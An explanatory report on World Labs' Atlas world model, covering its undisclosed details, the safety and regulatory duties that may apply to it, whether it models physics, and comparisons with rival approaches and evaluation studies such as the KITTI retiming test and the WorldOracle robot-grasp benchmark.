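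Outsiders can't test how much a camera input improves Atlas, for example by training a version without poses. They can estimate this for MiniMax H3 because other developers have built on it.

*cosmos3-nano*, NVIDIA's page for one of its world models, lists safety measures in its opening description, including mandatory input screening and SynthID watermarks, hidden marks that software can detect in generated images and video.

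Google's Genie 3 is a better comparison for Atlas because it is also closed. Google's August 2025 announcement gave no parameter count or list of training data either, but it had a section on limitations, including the small range of actions, inaccurate versions of real places and sessions that lasted only a few minutes.

World Labs is quite open about other work. Its researchers published a technical report on *World Tracing* in June, and in April the company released a "technical deep dive" into Spark 2.0, its software for displaying splats on the web. It has more to gain from sharing these because better tools for splats make Atlas's output more useful.

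### Reasons to withhold details

World Labs hasn't explained why it withheld these details, but competition is an obvious reason. TWIML AI's *World Models and the Future of Spatial AI with Justin Johnson*, the page for a podcast interview, says there is still no established recipe for building world models. A rival that learned which design and mix of data worked for Atlas could avoid months of failed experiments. AMD, which has agreed to buy World Labs, has a similar interest in secrecy.

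Naming the training data could also attract lawsuits from people who own the photographs or 3D models in it. Licences with data suppliers may require confidentiality. A full description of the safety filters would help people get around them.

These are good reasons to withhold the architecture, the data and the exact filters, but much weaker reasons to withhold details of the evaluations. A competitor would learn little about how to build Atlas from the number of raters, the list of test photographs or the videos that lost. Publishing known failures might reduce sales, but customers discover the failures anyway.

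### Safety measures

World Labs has some safeguards for its services, but the documents describing them predate Atlas. In March, it listed OpenAI and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, as providers of AI moderation that detects harmful user content in text, images and other media. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* forbids users to circumvent filters. In its January terms, World Labs also promises risk management "consistent with industry standards", but doesn't name a standard.

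Atlas probably uses at least some of the same moderation, but outsiders don't know what that moderation blocks or how often it fails. Conventional filters detect violent or sexual material, whereas some of Atlas's risks come from ordinary pictures. For example, a stalker could upload a few photographs of someone's home to work out its layout. World Labs hasn't said whether it tested Atlas for this kind of misuse.

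### Training-data and labelling rules

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their website before offering a system to the public in California. The summary must include the sources and approximate size of the datasets, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. Developers must also disclose whether they used synthetic data, which could settle the question about computer-generated scenes.

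Atlas generates images and video, so AB 2013 appears to cover it. The September trial for selected partners may not have counted as a public offer, but the November release almost certainly did. In mid-November, World Labs' homepage linked to its terms, privacy policy and security page, but not to a training-data summary. This doesn't show that World Labs broke the law, because AB 2013 doesn't require a homepage link and the summary could be elsewhere on the site.

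The European Union's AI Act similarly requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used to train them. Providers must also prepare technical documentation for regulators and business customers, but not for the public, so the lack of a public paper wouldn't break that requirement.

It isn't clear that these duties apply to Atlas, because they cover models offered in the EU and Zhang didn't say whether the supported regions include EU countries. World Labs' terms don't clarify this, since their clauses on the AI Act concern only how customers use the service.

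The size of the training run matters too. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ calculations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. This is only a guide, since the model must also be able to do a wide range of tasks. A common estimate of a transformer's training compute is

C ≈ 6 N D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in training. A model with 33 billion parameters, the size of MiniMax H3, would pass the threshold after about 500 billion tokens. At the rate World Labs once estimated for interactive 4K video, that is only about 1,400 hours of footage. Atlas may well be over the threshold, but nobody can confirm it without knowing N and D.

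Since August 2026, the AI Act has required providers of new systems to mark generated images, video, audio and text in a form that software can detect. California's AI Transparency Act requires hidden labels in images, video and audio, but only from providers with more than a million monthly users. World Labs hasn't published how many users it has.

The January terms forbid users from removing any watermarks World Labs embeds, but that doesn't establish whether it embeds them in Atlas's output. Neither law lists 3D scenes as content that providers must label. A video exported from Viewfinder would need a label wherever these rules apply, but it is less clear whether a splat file of the same room would.

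## Is Atlas a step from generated video toward a model of the physical world?

Atlas is a step towards modelling the shape of the physical world. World Labs has shown much less of how Atlas handles movement, and it hasn't shown Atlas itself predicting what an action will cause. The company expects one model to do all of this eventually, though its rivals think the work should start somewhere else.

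### Li's argument for spatial intelligence

Fei-Fei Li explained the reasoning behind World Labs in her November 2025 essay *From Words to Worlds*. She called language models "wordsmiths in the dark" because they have little experience of the physical world. People use what she calls spatial intelligence to park a car, catch keys or pour coffee without looking. Li concluded that AI needs world models before it can guide robots through homes or help architects walk through buildings that don't exist yet.

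As part of her evidence, she wrote that the best models combining language and images at the time rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size, and that AI video often lost coherence after a few seconds. Video has improved since then, as Atlas's one-minute example shows. Her evidence also doesn't rule out that more training on images could fix the weaknesses of the 2025 models.

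Li's argument about how models represent video is stronger. Most models turn a video into a one- or two-dimensional sequence, which she said makes it needlessly difficult to count the different chairs in a short clip. If the camera passes a chair twice, that one chair appears at two places in the sequence. Atlas attaches a pose to every image, so it has the information to work out that both views show the same chair.

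Li also set three requirements for a world model. It should generate worlds that are consistent in appearance, geometry and physics. It should accept many kinds of input, and it should output the next state of the world when given an action. Atlas accepts several kinds of input and does well on geometry, but neither of World Labs' published tests measured physics. The only actions Atlas takes as input are camera movements, so it doesn't meet the last requirement.

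### Renderers, simulators and planners

In June 2026, World Labs sorted world models by what they output. The categories come from a diagram that researchers have used for decades, which shows the same loop as a robot simulation. The state of the world produces observations, an agent uses them to choose an action, and the action changes the state.

| Type | Output | Main requirement | Examples from World Labs |
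| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renderer | Observations, as images for people to look at | Looking right | Genie 3, RTFM |
| Simulator | State | Accurate geometry, physics and motion | Marble, as a "first move" |
| Planner | Actions | Choosing what to do next | Models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements |

In the equations for robot simulation, a renderer implements g and a planner implements π. A simulator supplies the state s and, if anything in the scene moves, the physics function f.

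World Labs considers the simulator the most important of the three. A program that has the state can calculate what a camera would see and what a push would do, whereas images alone may not correspond to any coherent physical structure. The company's example is a generated drone shot of a city that looks flawless from above but falls apart when someone tries to drive through its streets.

When asked about the launch, World Labs staff placed Atlas somewhere between a renderer and a simulator. It generates views, and it can also output explicit 3D scenes that help with simulation. They don't count it as a planner because it doesn't predict actions for a robot.

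But the staff described simulators as models that predict how the world responds to actions. The June definition is looser because it requires only a "geometrically, physically or dynamically faithful" representation. An accurate 3D model of an empty room would meet that requirement, so the case for calling Atlas partly a simulator is good under the June definition but poor under the staff's description.

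World Labs has also used different labels for Atlas. In September, it wrote that Atlas "serves as a world simulator". Two months later, it envisioned models like Atlas as "generative renderers", which is closer to what it has demonstrated.

In a 2026 interview with Stanford HAI, the institute she co-founded, Li said engineers would use simulators to test bridge designs under wind stress. Atlas could reconstruct the shape of a bridge from photographs, but an engineer would need other software to calculate how far it would sway in the wind.

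### What a picture of a cup leaves out

World Labs expects the categories to merge because it believes they all draw on the same knowledge. It argues, for example, that a model that can draw a cup from every side should also be able to work out how the cup reacts to a push and how a hand could pick it up.

This example combines three abilities. Camera consistency means keeping the cup in the same place while the camera moves around it. Motion prediction means working out where the cup will be in half a second if it is already sliding towards the edge of the table. Action prediction means working out how the result would differ if someone pushed the cup near its rim instead of near its base.

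A little physics shows how much camera consistency contributes to action prediction. Suppose a hand pushes slowly and horizontally on a mug at height h. The mug has mass m, and w is half the width of its base. It starts to slide when the force reaches

μ m g₀

where μ is the friction coefficient and g₀ is the acceleration due to gravity. It starts to tip when the force reaches

m g₀ w / h

The mug therefore tips before it slides if h is greater than w / μ. With a base 6 centimetres wide and a friction coefficient of 0.4, the limit is 7.5 centimetres, so pushing a 10-centimetre mug at the rim knocks it over. On a slicker table with a coefficient of 0.25, the limit is 12 centimetres, so the same push makes it slide.

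Photographs from enough angles establish w and h but not μ. World Labs' argument is therefore half right, because an accurate shape is necessary for the prediction but not sufficient. A model could learn typical friction from videos of mugs sliding and tipping, which are different training data from photographs of motionless mugs. World Labs acknowledges that 3D data with material properties is far scarcer than internet video.

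Nearly all the Atlas demonstrations concern camera consistency. The bullet-time videos freeze the action while the camera moves, so they provide little evidence of how well Atlas predicts motion, and the drifting cars and waves in other clips are easy to predict. No demonstration clearly tests action prediction. The robot handling simulations include objects that respond to a robot, but World Labs hasn't explained which parts of the simulations come from Atlas.

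### Learning actions from video

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 learns directly what should happen after each key press. According to Google's *Ask a Techspert*, it simulates effects such as rain and spilled water without a game engine, and a ball on the floor rolls away when the user bumps into it.

The best argument for this approach is that one model can learn about water, smoke and cloth from video, so nobody has to write separate rules for each. World Labs concedes that conventional simulations need vastly more computation when solid objects, fluids and cloth interact. A video model does roughly the same amount of computation for each frame whether it shows an empty room or a flooding one.

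Google has also moved beyond laboratory demonstrations. In January, it opened a prototype to US subscribers to its most expensive plan (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, *Project Genie*, 2026). heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs* (2026) reports that Google later announced an extension that uses real locations from Street View. According to the newsletter article *World models*, Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, has built a simulation tool on Genie 3.

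Other companies now offer a wider range of actions than key presses. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes a model, announced two days after Atlas, that lets users type an action for any character or for the whole scene, such as a sword slash or a flood. The model generates 720p video at 24 frames a second, with sound, and sessions have no preset length. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) describes an earlier family of models, including a version that takes robot commands. Atlas doesn't accept typed actions or robot commands.

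Users of GWM Worlds 2 can also define the physical rules of their world. That is useful for a game, but it shows that an impressive response to an action isn't necessarily accurate. For example, a flood can look convincing even if the water rises twice as fast as the pipes would allow.

### Predicting without pixels

Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found AMI Labs, objects to generating pixels at all. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* quotes his aim of building systems that can reason, plan and "understand the physical world". He laid out the idea in a 2022 position paper.

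His method, called a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), compresses each image into a short list of numbers and predicts the next list instead of the next image. In its simplest form, training minimises

L = ‖ P(E(x_t), a_t) − E(x_(t+1)) ‖²

Here x_t is the image at time t, a_t is the action, E is the network that compresses images and P is the network that makes the prediction. A robot about to cross a garden needs to know where the gate is, but not how each leaf moves. E can leave out the movement of the leaves, which a video model has to draw. According to i-SCOOP, AMI Labs' central complaint is that models can waste most of their capacity on such unneeded details.

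If E turns every image into the same list of numbers, P can predict the next list perfectly and L is zero, but the model has learned nothing. To prevent this, developers add other terms to the loss, which can make training unstable. French Tech Journal reports that LeWorldModel, a JEPA by LeCun and colleagues, trains stably from raw pixels with only two loss terms. It has about 15 million parameters and plans 48 times faster than alternatives based on much larger pretrained models.

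Speed like this matters to a robot that has to compare hundreds of possible movements before it makes one. But in *What Should a Robot Dream About?*, modanesh, a blogger who leans towards LeCun's side, points out that the most capable robot world models of 2026 are video models, which is a problem for the view that generating pixels is nearly a dead end. The post suggests that Li and LeCun's supporters may be describing different products. Li wants one model for every user, including people who need to see the result. A robot gripper doesn't need a beautiful picture, but a film director does, and so couldn't replace Atlas with LeWorldModel, however much LeWorldModel had learned about physics.

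### Writing the physics down

A physics engine is a program that calculates motion from equations its developers wrote. Engineers can inspect every quantity, change the friction on one table and rerun the test with everything else the same. They can also find out why a result is wrong, which is very difficult with a neural network. There is interest in giving learned models this kind of structure too. *From Pixels to States* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proposes rethinking interactive world models as game engines.

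The engine still needs an accurate scene, and Atlas could be most useful for supplying one. World Labs warns that AI-generated geometry can look correct but have the wrong scale or contain surfaces that pass through each other. If the bottom of a cup starts 1 centimetre inside the table, many engines will push the two apart so hard that the cup jumps into the air.

Scale errors are less dramatic but just as harmful. An object that falls from a height H takes

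√(2H / g₀)

to reach the floor. From a table 80 centimetres high, that is 0.40 seconds. If a reconstruction makes the room twice its real size, the table is 1.6 metres high and the fall takes 0.57 seconds. A robot that learned to catch falling objects there would close its hand too late. Every photograph of the oversized room could still look right.

World Labs already combines learned scenes with physics engines, in Marble's collision meshes and in its robotics work. This approach is sensible for Atlas too, because Atlas wouldn't have to learn friction. However, someone has to supply the physical properties of every object that moves.

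### Testing whether the scene follows the action

Two recent experiments compared the output of video models with recordings of real events. *Driving World Models Move the Camera, Not the Scene* (Feng and Ao, 2026) tested models that predict what a car's camera will see if the car follows a given plan. A planning program might use such a model to predict the effect of slowing down.

No recording exists of what a car would have seen had it driven differently, so Feng and Ao retimed real drives. At half speed, the car reaches at step 24 the place it actually reached at step 12, so the image and laser measurements from step 12 show what the slower car would have seen. This works for everything in the scene that stays still.

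They then measured how much the predicted distances changed between two plans, compared with the true change:

α = Σ Δd̂ Δd / Σ (Δd)²

Δd is the true difference in a point's distance between the two plans, and Δd̂ is the difference in the model's videos. Suppose a parked car is 20 metres ahead and the recorded drive covers 10 metres. At half speed the moving car would cover only 5 metres, so the parked car should be 15 metres away instead of 10, and Δd is 5 metres. A model with an α of 0.18 changes the distance by only 0.9 metres, so the planner would get almost the same estimate of danger whether or not it braked.

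These are the results for four of the five released models on KITTI, a set of recorded drives:

| Model | Camera path length at half speed (1 is correct) | α at half speed | α at 1.5 times speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DrivingWorld | 1.02 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Epona | 1.18 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| GEM | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Orbis 2 | 1.42 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Real video | 1 | 0.64–0.73 | 0.66–0.71 |

The remaining model, Vista, barely responded. Real video scores below 1 because the software that estimates depth from images understates differences in distance. DrivingWorld's camera covered almost exactly the right distance at half speed, but the scene changed by about a quarter as much as in real video.

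To find the cause, Feng and Ao gave DrivingWorld real frames from the slower drive as context, and α rose to 0.61. It stayed at 0.61 when they switched the plan back to the original speed. The context frames determined the geometry, and the plan made almost no difference. A small model they trained for comparison also ignored the plan when it came as a list of numbers, but used it when it came as a depth map.

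The remedy needs no training. It generates one video at the recorded speed, estimates its depth, moves the pixels to where the planned camera would see them, and has the model fill the holes. With this method, video from three of the models reflected a 54-centimetre sideways camera shift nearly as well as the real scene does.

The study is about driving, but it measures camera consistency more than physics because it checks points that don't move. It did not include Atlas, which might do better because World Labs trained it from scratch with a pose for every image and it can generate depth as well as colour. But a correct camera path doesn't prove that the scene is right, and the driving models failed at something World Labs says Atlas does well.

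The same recordings could test Atlas directly. The car that recorded KITTI carried paired left and right cameras 54 centimetres apart, so a tester could give Atlas a left image, ask for the view from the right camera, and compare the result with the real right image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a tree 10 metres away should shift 54 pixels between the two images, and a building 50 metres away should shift about 11.

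The other experiment tests action prediction. *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O’Shei, 2026) describes WorldOracle, a benchmark from a team at several universities and companies, including Nvidia. The team gave seven world models the starting images and movements from real robot recordings, then compared the generated videos with the recordings. In one recording, a robot reached for a piece of fruit and missed, but a model's video showed the gripper lifting the fruit.

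On one set of recordings, Nvidia's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the position of the robot's arm but only 45.4 for the object it handled. Errors also built up over time. Its image accuracy score was 53.99 over the first thirty seconds and 26.60 over whole recordings. GE-Sim 2.0 fell much less, from 73.86 to 63.33, so a decline as steep as Cosmos 3's isn't inevitable.

O'Shei blames training data in which most grasps succeed. If 95 of 100 recorded grasps succeed, a model that always shows success is right 95% of the time without learning anything about contact. A developer who used that model to test a robot with a real success rate of 50% would see the robot succeed every time.

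Nobody could run WorldOracle on the current Atlas, because it doesn't accept robot movements as input. WorldOracle's results matter more for what World Labs might build next. If the company trains a later model to accept actions as input, good-looking video of robots at work won't be enough to show that the model has learned what those actions cause.

### Will scale settle it?

Many researchers expect larger models and more data to solve these problems. heise online's interview with two members of Google's Genie team compares today's world models to language models in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. Supporters can point out that Genie 3 learned in training to keep its worlds consistent for minutes, without being programmed to do so. World Labs also expects Atlas to keep improving with scale.

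Vincent Sitzmann of MIT goes further, predicting that "computer vision as we know it is about to go away" (quoted in Woods, 2026, *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*). He argues that researchers keep refining models for separate tasks such as 3D reconstruction, while world models skip those steps and solve a much more general problem. Atlas only partly fits this view. It does many jobs with one model, but World Labs kept camera poses and depth maps, two of the traditional intermediate steps, at the centre of its design.

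Feng and Ao's work suggests a reason why more video might not be enough. In the KITTI recordings, the car's past speed explains 90% of the variation in its speed over the next 2.4 seconds. Suppose it explained all of it, so that the plan p was always some function q of the history H. Then

F(H, p) = F(H, q(H))

for every recorded drive. A model that uses the plan and one that ignores it make the same predictions and get the same training error, however many drives the developers add. The difference appears only when someone asks about a plan the driver wouldn't have chosen.

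Real data isn't quite that bad, and supporters of scale can reply that a large enough collection will include many sudden stops and missed grasps. But the type of data matters as well as the amount. After Feng and Ao trained DrivingWorld and Orbis 2 further on ordinary drives, the models scored better on following the path but responded worse to slowing down. Training on retimed drives helped, but the best response was still only half that of real video.

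This problem is probably much smaller for the camera movements Atlas learns. Two tourists can photograph the same building from different positions, so the second pose can't be predicted from the first picture, and a model has to use the pose it is given. Pushes and grasps are different because ordinary video rarely records how hard someone pushed or what a different push would have done. The robots World Labs acquired with SceniX may be a better source of data, because their recordings can pair each movement, including failed ones, with the command that caused it.
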